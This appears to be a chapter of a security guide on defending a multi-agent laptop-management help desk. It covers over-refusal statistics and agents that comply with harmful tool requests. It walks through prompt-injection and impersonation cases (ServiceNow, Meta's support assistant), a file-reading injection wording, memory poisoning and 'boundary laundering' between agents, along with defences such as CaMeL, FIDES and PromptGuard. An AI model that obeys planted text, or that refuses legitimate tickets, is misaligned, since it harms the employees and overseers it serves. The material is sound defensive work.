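Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it adds in production. In the middle column, the gap between a score and 100 percent roughly measures over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate work. In the programming test, Opus 5 completed the most permitted requests and refused the fewest malicious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has since reported the same pattern for Opus 5.5, which helped with permitted security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Anthropic found the opposite trade-off in Sonnet 5, which refuses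 malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refuses more.

Some refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that screen requests before or while the model answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, and that the company considers the safeguards equally robust. These classifiers look for high-risk security work and biology research, so they aren't designed to catch an ordinary request to wipe a laptop.

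Over-refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models refused 0.4 to 2.8 percent of the harmless prompts in an older chat test, but 15.2 to 45.2 percent in a newer one with harder prompts. A company has to test its agents on its own tickets to learn how many legitimate ones they will refuse.

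Refusal rates from chat don't carry over to agents either. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight openly available models the same harmful requests with and without tools. When the models had tools and were told to use them, refusal rates fell in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, from refusing 94.1 percent of requests to 9.6 percent. Refusal rates also fell in all eight when tools were available but the models were told to answer in words. Anthropic noticed something similar in February 2026 when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on computer tasks. The Decoder quotes the company as finding kinds of misuse there that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions".

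Better training could narrow that gap, but it wouldn't help with the theft report. Anthropic's malicious prompts ask for things that its usage policy forbids, so the harm is recognisable from the request. A false theft report can have the same wording as an honest one, so a model that sees only the wording must refuse both at the same rate. If it were strict enough to stop 90 percent of the false reports, it would also turn away 90 percent of the employees whose laptops really were stolen. Refusal is useful when the harm is visible in the request, for example when an employee asks for hidden monitoring software on a colleague's laptop. The company's records show whether a particular person is authorised to wipe a particular device.

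### Impostors at the help desk

Human support staff also have difficulty verifying who is making a request. In July 2025, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Canada, Australia and the UK updated a joint advisory on a criminal group called Scattered Spider. They report that group members posed as employees and convinced help-desk staff to reset passwords and to transfer the employees' multi-factor authentication (MFA), the second proof of identity required at sign-in, to a device the attackers controlled. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a group it calls Muddled Libra that got an account password changed within a few minutes and later had the victim's MFA reset.

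After such a transfer, the attacker can pass the sign-in check as the employee, so the laptop company's portal is only as trustworthy as the company's procedure for replacing a lost phone. If the accounts agent handles that procedure, an attacker can start with that agent and then use a valid sign-in to make requests to the device agent.

In 2026, Meta's AI support assistant let attackers get password reset links for other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had introduced the assistant in March with the ability to reset passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. People locked out of Instagram could ask for a reset link by email, but the system did not properly check that the address they gave belonged to the account, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general.

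Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Meta calls its count for Nebraska an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets, and the 20,225 total probably includes such cases too. The attackers could not log in to accounts with two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers described the same limit.

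Sources disagree about how much the AI was at fault. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares AI bots to human support staff, whom attackers can also persuade and trick. Meta maintains that the assistant worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate part of the code. The company has an interest in that explanation, but under either one, ordinary software has to compare the address with the one on file before sending any link. Meta promises to fix this check before it relaunches the tool. It says it disabled the assistant on the day it identified the attacks, but The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that users were still losing accounts after Meta had announced a fix.

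### Impersonating a ServiceNow administrator

In January 2026, AppOmni disclosed a flaw in ServiceNow, CVE-2025-12420, that let an outsider without an account act as any user whose email address he knew. Aaron Costello, who had also found the second-order injection in Now Assist, discovered the flaw. ServiceNow accepts messages from outside chat tools and has to match each sender to an employee. For some newly added connections, it checked a secret that was identical on every customer's system, then identified the employee by email address alone, without requiring a password or MFA.

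Costello considers these two mistakes a relatively small risk by themselves. An attacker could have written to human support staff in an administrator's name, but would not have received their replies. With an agent, the attacker didn't need replies. Costello had ServiceNow's record-management agent create a new user and give it the administrator role. He then set a password for that user through the normal reset page.

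The agent asked for confirmation before each of the two changes, but the attacker posing as the administrator could give it in the same chat. Costello had recommended this kind of supervised execution as a defense against planted text. It gives no protection when the attacker controls the confirmation channel.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, by replacing the credentials and removing the agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that most of the systems ServiceNow hosts received the update, and that customers who host their own systems received patches. Those customers need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents and at least version 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. The Hacker News found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, and GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420*, lists exploitation as "none".

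Similar mistakes could exist in connections that customers build themselves. AppOmni recommends requiring MFA whenever ServiceNow links an outside chat identity to an employee. The script that makes the link also has to carry out the MFA check, so changing the setting alone isn't enough. The attack could also start an active agent that nobody had deployed to a chat channel, so AppOmni advises companies to switch off agents they no longer use.

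### How routing loses the requester

According to AppOmni's reconstruction, ServiceNow puts the caller's name and message into the agents' short-term memory before it divides up the work, so the agents had a caller identity to act on, but it was false. The laptop company can have the opposite problem if the portal establishes the right identity but the routing agent leaves it out.

Suppose an employee asks for a colleague's laptop to be wiped and claims that his manager agreed. He signed in properly, but the manager has never heard of the request.

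| From and to | Message | Status of the manager's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Portal to routing agent | Requester: employee 4417. "Please wipe laptop LT-2291, it was stolen. My manager has agreed." | A claim by the requester |
| Routing agent to device agent | "Wipe stolen laptop LT-2291. Approved." | A statement without a source |
| Device agent to tool server | Wipe LT-2291; reason: theft, approved | The recorded reason for the wipe |
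| Tool server to Intune | Wipe command with the device's identifier | Absent |

The routing agent's short summary keeps the device, the action and the reason, but by replacing "my manager has agreed" with "approved", it leaves out who made the claim. The device agent can't recover that information from the message, however capable its model is. A builder can instruct the routing agent to report claims as claims, which should help, but the safety of the wipe then depends on how a model words a sentence.

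Structured fields that travel alongside the text preserve the difference. For the same request, they would contain the following.

| Field | Value | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Employee 4417 | Portal, from the sign-in |
| Sign-in method | Password and phone code, 09:12 today | Sign-in system |
| Device | LT-2291 | Requester, checked against the inventory |
| Registered owner | Employee 3068 | Device inventory |
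| Approval claimed | Yes, by the requester | Routing agent |
| Approval recorded | None | Approval system |

The routing agent may write only to the field for claimed approval. When the tool server decides whether to allow a wipe, it ignores that field and looks up the recorded approval. In this case it finds that employee 4417 doesn't own the laptop and that nobody has approved the wipe, so it rejects the call.

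The fields must also stay attached to the right job. A misled agent can supply the wrong ticket number, so the software that runs the agents should attach the number when it starts the job and give the model no way to change it.

### Requests split into parts

Checking each request separately still misses some attacks. For example, someone using an employee's account might ask to change the phone number on file on Monday, ask to receive sign-in codes on another device on Wednesday, and report a laptop stolen on Friday. Employees make all of these requests for legitimate reasons, and different agents may handle them in sessions that share no memory. But the sequence could mean that an attacker has taken over the account and is using the theft report to have the owner's laptop wiped.

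A single ticket can produce the same problem without any effort by the attacker, because the routing agent splits requests. For example, the accounts agent may receive a change of phone number and the device agent a wipe, while neither receives the whole request.

The check therefore needs the requester's history. The tool server can keep this history because every consequential call passes through the server, whichever agent makes the call. Before a wipe, the server would look up recent password resets, changes of contact details and newly registered devices. It should search by the affected account and laptop as well as by requester, because an attacker with two stolen accounts can split the steps between them.

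A history of these changes is weak evidence of bad intent, because an employee who loses a bag with her phone and laptop in it will ask for all three within a day. An attacker can also avoid suspicion by waiting until the changes are older than the period the server searches. A suspicious sequence is a better reason to demand stronger proof of identity than to reject the request outright. It also affects which proof is useful, since a phone number that someone changed on Monday can't be used to confirm a wipe on Friday.

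### A procedure for checking a request

The tool server should run these checks in ordinary code before it passes a destructive command to Intune. The agents can collect information for the server, but they don't decide the outcome.

1. **Authenticate the session.** Take the requester's identity from the sign-in, never from the text of the ticket. An email to the support address can open a ticket, but the sender has to sign in to the portal before anything destructive happens. For a wipe, ask for MFA again even if the employee signed in that morning.
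2. **Look up ownership and role.** Compare the requester with the laptop's registered owner and with a list of people who may order wipes for others. The agents must have no way to edit either record. If the device agent can also change a laptop's owner, an attacker can have himself registered first and pass the check afterwards.
3. **Confirm through a second channel.** Contact the registered owner using details that were on file before any recent changes. A reply in the chat or email thread where the request arrived doesn't count, as Costello's demonstration made clear.
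4. **Delay what nobody can undo.** Notify the owner when the waiting period starts, and let them cancel the wipe during it. Meanwhile the pipeline can end the employee's sessions and reset her password, using contact details that meet the same standard as in step 3.

The insider who wants a colleague's laptop wiped fails at step 2. MFA should stop the thief with the bought password at step 1, although he would pass step 2. If he has persuaded someone to move the account's MFA to his own phone, a call to the owner's old number can still expose him.

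If the laptop really has been stolen, delaying the wipe gives a thief who has it online and unlocked time to copy files. The delay matters little while the laptop is offline, because the wipe command wouldn't arrive anyway. A company might choose a delay of one hour for the finance director's laptop and a working day for a training-room machine. Whatever the delay, someone has to read the owner's objection when it arrives, including at night.

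An employee who has lost both her phone and her laptop can't complete step 1 or step 3, so she needs another route, such as a manager who identifies her on a video call or a visit to the office with an identity document. Impostors will claim to be in her position, as they did with human help desks, so this route has to be as strict as the usual procedure. An agent can book the call or visit, but it shouldn't have permission to waive it.

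An employee who requests a wipe of his own laptop to destroy evidence passes all four steps. He is who he claims to be, the laptop is registered to him, and he will confirm the request by phone. Stopping him requires a second person who has the authority to refuse and some reason to be suspicious.

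## Limiting what each agent is able to do

Even if the company checks requesters carefully, the device agent can still use a tool that can wipe any of the company's 5,000 laptops. If a check has a gap, or planted text reaches the agent by a path nobody identified, the agent's rights determine how much damage it can do. The company can narrow those rights for each ticket, but it first has to decide whose authority the agent should act under when it calls a tool.

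### Three permissions for one call

In the pipeline's first version, a call carries only the device agent's own authority. A safer rule allows a call only when the requester, the agent and the current task all permit it:

allowed calls = R ∩ A ∩ T

R is the set of calls that company policy lets this requester order, A is the set that the agent's role includes, and T is the set that the current task needs. The agent may make a call only if it is in all three sets (R ∩ A ∩ T). R has to come from company policy because an ordinary employee has no administrative rights in Intune.

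Suppose employee 3068 reports that someone stole her laptop, LT-2291.

| Call by the device agent | Requester may order it | Agent's role includes it | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe LT-2291 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Wipe the finance director's laptop | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Reset the employee's password | Yes | No, the accounts agent does this | Yes | Refused |
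| Rename LT-2291 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) extends this idea to chains of agents. Each time one agent delegates to another, software outside the model limits the receiving agent to the resources, actions and kinds of data permitted both to the delegating agent and to the receiving agent's role. Bans on combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external email, accumulate along the chain. An agent can therefore never have wider rights than the one that called it. Whoever starts the session declares the task's limits in advance, so the model has no part in setting them.

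Muruaga tested these rules with software that inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, data theft fell from 75–100 percent to zero in all four areas. Limits based on the declared task reduced destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 percent and manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. The share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested.

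The attacks that remained show the risk of defining T too broadly. Muruaga notes that coarse categories of action make an attack more likely to fit the declared task. If the laptop company defines a task as "device action", a request to locate a laptop also permits a wipe. Muruaga's system also relies on other software to check individual arguments, so the tool server still has to confirm which laptop the call names.

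### An administrator's agent reads an outsider's ticket

Limiting an agent to actions that the requester's rights, the agent's tools and the task all allow gives little protection when the requester has broad rights. Suppose an administrator tells an agent to clear the overnight queue, and an email in that queue contains a planted instruction to wipe the finance director's laptop. The administrator may wipe any laptop, the agent has the wipe tool, and clearing the queue can include wiping stolen devices, so all three limits allow the wipe. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow exploited the same weakness, since the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started them.

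The rule accounts for who started the work but not for whose text influenced it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, its designers must make it impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. For the laptop company, this means that text from an untrusted author must not influence the choice of a privileged action.

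An author can be trusted for some actions and not others. Employee 3068 may order a wipe of LT-2291, so a report she submits while signed in may lead to one, but it may not influence a call on anyone else's laptop. In the formula, R becomes the intersection of the rights of everyone whose text influenced the call. Wiping the finance director's laptop is then not in R, because the outsider has no right to do it, even though the administrator does.

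This rule would stop much of a help desk's work if applied literally, because tickets are meant to influence what happens next. Software also can't reliably tell which words in a prompt influenced a model's answer, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. A single outside email in the agent's context would then block every later wipe.

### Reading the ticket without obeying it

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that let an agent use outside text while limiting the text's effect. The table applies them to the laptop pipeline.

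| Pattern | What the builder does | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Lets the model match a ticket to one of a few fixed procedures, without seeing their results | Get the wrong procedure selected |
| Plan-then-execute | Has the agent fix its list of calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | Gives each ticket to a separate model without tools, which returns an answer in a fixed form | Falsify the answer about its own ticket |
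| Dual LLM | Lets one model plan and call tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Falsify a value that the planning model handles without seeing it |
| Code-then-execute | Has the planning model write a program that handles such values | Falsify a value in the program |
| Context minimisation | Deletes the employee's message once the model has turned it into a structured request | Distort the structured request |

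The paper works through ten applications, including a customer service chatbot, but doesn't measure attacks on them. It recommends combining patterns and building agents for specific jobs, on the grounds that a general-purpose agent probably can't be secured with current models.

The easiest way for a help desk to relax this restriction is to let only typed fields through. A model without tools reads the ticket and returns a category from a fixed list and a correctly formatted serial number. A planted instruction doesn't fit into a serial number, but it can still make the model return the serial number of the wrong laptop. Choosing one laptop out of 5,000 takes only about 12.3 bits of information (log₂ 5,000), which any valid serial number carries. The tool server therefore still has to check the laptop's registered owner.

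Another relaxation is to fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted text. This suits a monthly inventory report, whose steps are always the same. The steps for a ticket depend on its content, so the company would first extract the category from the ticket and then use a plan its staff wrote for that category. The plan for a theft might be to look up the requester's laptops, end her sessions and request a wipe. Text on a supplier's web page could not add a step to this plan.

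### CaMeL

Another option is to label every piece of data with its origin and track it through the agent's work. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2025, combines these labels with a fixed plan and two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a technician asks an agent to find the serial number in a ticket and order a replacement battery for that laptop.

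1. The planning model receives the technician's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, fetches the ticket and stores its text in a variable.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts the serial number. The interpreter stores this in another variable.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
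5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

Text planted in the ticket can change the serial number, but it can't add a wipe to the program. Labels cover cases where a changed value is itself dangerous. For example, the version of CaMeL tested on AgentDojo allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

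Other researchers have since measured how many legitimate tasks CaMeL can complete. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. Its authors had an interest in the result because they were comparing CaMeL with their own system, which completed 59, and they had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run it. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on. In Nikolaou and colleagues' results, it completed 49 of 97 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

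These figures come from different models and set-ups, but all of them show a large loss. Better models should recover part of it. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 of the 97 plans failed under both CaMeL and their extension of it because the plans did not do what the user wanted. Both systems blocked another 17 on security grounds, and a more capable model won't necessarily find a permitted way to do those tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a remedy called endorsement, in which a programmer explicitly accepts some untrusted values. This recovered tasks but reduced security.

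### FIDES

Microsoft researchers took a more flexible approach with FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). A FIDES agent chooses each step as it goes. Whenever a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

The model can pass that variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation counts as untrusted and a policy in ordinary code blocks consequential calls. Labels can also list a text's possible authors. If Ann or Bob could have written one text and Carol another, all three count as possible authors of anything the agent derives from both texts.

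FIDES can also consider an answer's type. A yes-or-no answer extracted from an untrusted email carries only one bit of outside influence, so a policy may allow it where it would reject free text. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their measurements, which used GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Area | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
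|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without a policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policy, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases they thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The policy therefore provides the guarantee, and hiding data in variables preserves some of the agent's usefulness. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, also raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

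Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the design deliberately prevents. Help desk tickets also contain instructions for the agent to follow, so the laptop company should expect a drop in completed tasks closer to that in banking than in office work.

The security result also depended on unusually accurate labels. The researchers marked every field where the benchmark plants an attack as untrusted. The laptop company has no list of where attacks will appear, so it has to use its own map of the fields outsiders can write to, and any field it wrongly labels as trusted remains open to attack.

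Defenses that limit an agent can sharply increase token use when the agent operates a computer through its screen, as it might with an administration console. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a defense built on CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's token use, while one built on FIDES added 29.6 times. The FIDES defense sends the full history back to the planning model at every step. Some attacks through the screen's contents still got past the paper's strongest checks.

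### When protected agents pass work to each other

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but the laptop company has several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with a routing agent that called on a database agent and a notification agent. All three ran on GPT-5.2, and each was protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

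The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data, and their programs did not change. The routing agent then included the summary in its written request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of a chain that contains a tool with untrusted output.

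The laptop company's routing agent writes to the device agent in the same way. Signing the messages would not help, because the routing agent did send them. Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction as text and uses a separate channel for values from untrusted sources, along with their labels. The receiving planning model can't open those values.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. However, protecting each agent separately failed against the attack designed to exploit the gap between agents. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest of the five models tested.

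*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) also separates the information in a message from the authority to act on it. No attack succeeded in its 2,240 attacked runs, and the agents completed the user's task securely in 1,607 of them. It is hard to judge how much the defense interferes with ordinary tasks, because even without an attack the undefended agents completed only 9 of 120 tasks securely, compared with 88 for the protected ones.

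CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they don't naturally express rules about order, such as requiring approval before a wipe. CaMeLoT adds such rules by translating the program into a diagram of its possible states and checking every path before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on a simulated security team whose agent can cut a computer off from the network. CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the gap doesn't indicate how often ordinary plans are unsafe.

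In another test, a user said time was short and asked the agent to skip approval. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. Its rule checks only that the plan requests approval before isolating the computer, so the approval tool has to halt the plan if the request is denied.

### Twelve attacks on four agent frameworks

Most builders start from an existing framework. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. All four used gpt-4o-mini, the older small model that Rashidi also tested.

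| Experiment | Attempted attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction in the user's request to read a secret file | One of four wordings triggered the tool in all frameworks except AutoGen |
| 2 | The same instruction in a retrieved document | Same as experiment 1 |
| 3 | Combining permitted tools to reach a secret file | Succeeded in all four |
| 4 | Running destructive system commands | Stopped in all four |
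| 5 | Passing an encoded instruction from a decoder to an executor | Succeeded in three, partly in LangChain |
| 6 | Redirecting a file link after the permission check | Succeeded in all four |
| 7 | Requesting a file outside the permitted folder | Stopped in all four |
| 8 | Passing a harmful command from a planner to an executor | Reached the executor, then stopped, in all four |
| 9 | Planting false statements in a conversation's history | Repeated in 66.9 to 92.8 percent of answers |
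| 10 | Planting false records in long-term memory | Repeated in 45.1 to 49.3 percent of answers |
| 11 | Forging a delegation from one agent to another | Succeeded without an authorisation check, failed with one |
| 12 | Claiming a reviewer's approval | Succeeded without verification, failed with it |

In the first two experiments, the legitimate task was to summarise a project report. Three wordings failed everywhere: a plain command to ignore earlier instructions, text laid out as a new task, and a claim to speak for the system's developers. The wording that worked presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary. None of the agents revealed the secret in its final answer, but three had already read it. At the laptop company, the equivalent would be a line describing a wipe as a normal part of the repair.

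The decoder in experiment 5 could only decode text, but its output went automatically to an executor that could create files. In LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, the executor created the file the attacker wanted. LangChain's executor also created a file, but with the wrong name because of a decoding error. Taking tools away from the agent that reads outside text did not prevent the attack, because its output went unchecked to an agent that still had them.

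In experiment 8, the planner could only read a maintenance request and write an instruction for an executor that had access to system commands. A vague request led to a harmless remote login command, which ran in a simulation. An explicit request led to a command that would have given an outsider control of the computer. This command reached the executor, but a check at the point of execution recognised its pattern and blocked it.

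All the controls that worked operated independently of the model's judgement of the text. In experiment 4, for instance, LangChain's agent adopted the destructive commands, but a configured approval step interrupted them. In experiment 11, software confirmed that the sending agent had the right to delegate before giving the receiving agent the file tool. In experiment 12, a coordinator checked the request against a structured approval record and ignored the claims in the message.

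Experiment 6 applies directly to delayed wipes. If the tool server checks a laptop's owner at the start of the delay, someone might change the inventory record before the delay ends, so the server has to repeat the check immediately before it contacts Intune.

Lazer and colleagues report success rates only for the two memory experiments and simple outcomes for the other ten, so an attack listed as "stopped" could still work occasionally. The long-term memory test is hard to interpret because the agents answered only 24 to 33 percent of questions correctly even without poisoned records. The protected versions included checks that the researchers had written themselves, so the results can't be used to rank the frameworks. A current model might resist the wording that fooled gpt-4o-mini, but switching models would not add a missing check between two agents.

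### Settings for the laptop company

Microsoft (2026) published guidance in August that recommends containing agents by constraining the actions they take without explicit user approval, limiting their impact and governing their permissions. The laptop company can implement these recommendations with a few settings.

The design of a pipeline should start by separating agents that read from agents that write. The agent that reads tickets gets no tools that change accounts or devices. It passes on only a category, a ticket number and typed fields, so the device agent never receives the free text. Experiment 5 shows why messages between agents should be restricted as well as tools.

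Teams of agents should be small. The device agent should accept work only from the routing agent, and automatic discovery should be off because AppOmni's attack relied on it. Software should enforce supervised mode for consequential tools. Muruaga points out that telling the agent in its prompt to ask first is no substitute, because the model can ignore the instruction. Organizations need to decide separately which actions require a second administrator's approval, for example through Intune's Multi Admin Approval.

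The tool server is the natural place to enforce R ∩ A ∩ T, provided that every call to Intune passes through it. It should therefore be the only component that holds the Intune credential. Muruaga's checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99 percent of cases on an idle machine, so the delay they add is not a reason to omit them.

Scopes based on device groups limit which laptops a call can affect. The device agent might handle standard employee laptops but not those of executives or of the administrators who would repair the damage after an attack. The company should test whether a scope set in Intune also restricts the application's credential. If it doesn't, the tool server has to keep its own list of permitted groups. The company should also review each new Intune function. For example, Intune now lets support staff with the necessary role-based permissions sign in to a Windows device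 remotely without involving its user. The device agent's role should not include that ability by default.

The last setting is a cap on the number of devices that agents can affect in a given time. If the company loses one or two laptops a week, a cap of two wipes an hour and five a day would rarely delay a legitimate ticket. An attacker with full control of the device agent would need 1,000 days to wipe all 5,000 laptops. The cap has to count devices rather than calls, because one call can assign a script to a whole group.

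Muruaga's system includes similar budgets, but they apply to a single session, and its security model assumes that an attacker can't work across sessions. Each ticket starts a new session, so the laptop company needs one counter for all tickets and agents. An attacker could also use up the day's allowance with false theft reports, so requests above the cap should go to a person rather than fail.

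### Whether only deterministic boundaries can be trusted

A deterministic boundary is a check in ordinary code that always gives the same decision for the same input. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that only such a boundary can secure an agent's permissions. Like David C, they start from the fact that a model receives instructions and data in a single stream. Without a reliable record, kept outside that stream, of where each part came from, any trained defence has to judge text by its content. An attacker controls that content, so some text will have a non-zero chance of passing as a trusted instruction.

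That probability could be one in two or one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't prove that every trained defence is too weak for a given purpose. Bhattarai and Vu respond that even a 5 percent success rate isn't reassuring when a single success can leak credentials. Their reasoning applies to wiping the finance director's laptop but not to misfiling a printer ticket.

Among the objections they expect, they give particular weight to the claim that nobody can write a gate that recognises every unsafe action. They reply that a gate only has to enforce the permissions that people have specified. It won't stop an authorised user from sending a harmful email, and they accept that it will sometimes block legitimate work. Their targets are fewer than 5 percent false blocks and less than a 10 percent drop in completed tasks. They report no results of their own, and with FIDES, GPT-4o's drop in completed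 tasks was far larger than 10 percent in every area.

*The Same Zero* (2026) has evidence for both sides. It compared defences on AgentDojo with 576 runs each.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Prompt hardening (stronger instructions to the model) | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| The paper's own gate | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Tool filter (a model selects the necessary tools in advance) | 0.0% | 25.0% |

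Prompt hardening roughly halved the attack rate with no visible loss of work, although the margins of error overlap. The gate did better, but a deterministic gate checks only what it was written to check, and this one's list of fields lacked the names that the benchmark's email tool uses for recipients.

The tool filter's result of zero successful attacks supports Bhattarai and Vu's argument. When Costa and colleagues tested the same defence with a different set-up, 20 attacks succeeded. A correctly written rule also stops attacks that nobody has tried yet, but a defence that relies on a model's choices may stop every attack in one test and still fail in another. Trained defences can also reduce the number of tasks completed. In *CT0* (2026), a learned guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but completed tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32.

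The laptop company can use model-level defences where it has no rule to enforce. For example, no permission check can determine whether a statement in an agent's memory is true, and the false statements in Lazer and colleagues' memory experiments didn't break any access rules. Hardened prompts are easy enough to add to every agent. But the company shouldn't raise the cap on wipes or widen the device agent's scope because a model resisted the attacks in a test.

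## Placing detectors along the pipeline

A cap of five wipes a day still allows five wrong ones. Detectors can catch some of these in time, and even a late alarm shows that something went wrong. How well a detector works depends largely on where it sits in the pipeline. At intake, it can check only the ticket's text. Further along, it can compare that text with the action an agent proposes. At the end, it can check the commands in the platform's log, but the log doesn't include the ticket text.

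A detector's false positive rate means little without its catch rate (recall), the share of attacks it flags. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the operator chooses, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The test case is an email to the laptop company's support address about a jamming printer. A line far down in the quoted text presents wiping the finance director's laptop as a routine step in the repair. The email enters the first version of the pipeline, which has no checks on requesters and no limits on the device agent, so only the detectors can stop it.

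### The incoming ticket

A classifier at intake reads the ticket's text before any agent does and labels it harmless or suspicious. One such classifier is Meta's PromptGuard 2, which has 86 million parameters and is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of detectors that Meta also uses in production. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, tested it on a private set of English prompts from sources absent from its training data. It caught 97.5 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and a version with 22 million parameters caught 88.7 percent. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version took 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller one took 19, so the delay at intake is negligible.

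The same test shows that the area under the curve, a common summary of accuracy across all thresholds, can mislead. PromptGuard 2 scored 0.98 on this measure and its predecessor scored 0.987, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the predecessor caught only 21.2 percent of attacks. A company that has to keep false alarms rare should judge detectors by their catch rate at a low false positive rate rather than by the area under the curve.

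Meta achieved the improvement partly by narrowing what the classifier detects. The first PromptGuard also tried to detect text that steers an agent towards a different goal without any jailbreak. It flagged too many harmless texts because it had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose. PromptGuard 2 looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Any classifier that receives only the ticket's text has the same difficulty as the first version, since a sentence about wiping a laptop can be ordinary or alarming depending on the ticket.

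On AgentDojo, PromptGuard 2 lowered the attack success rate from 17.6 to 7.5 percent, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 47.7 to 47.0 percent. Chennabasappa and colleagues caution that this test used one narrow kind of attack and that the classifier may not be enough against others.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a hosted service that covers both direct and indirect attacks (Shao, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*). A builder submits the user's prompt and any documents separately, and tool outputs count as documents, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Azure Prompt Shields*. The laptop company therefore has to decide whether each ticket field is a prompt or a document. An email from outside belongs with the documents, even though its author is also the person asking for help. Microsoft lets customers choose whether to block flagged content or pass it to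 a person.

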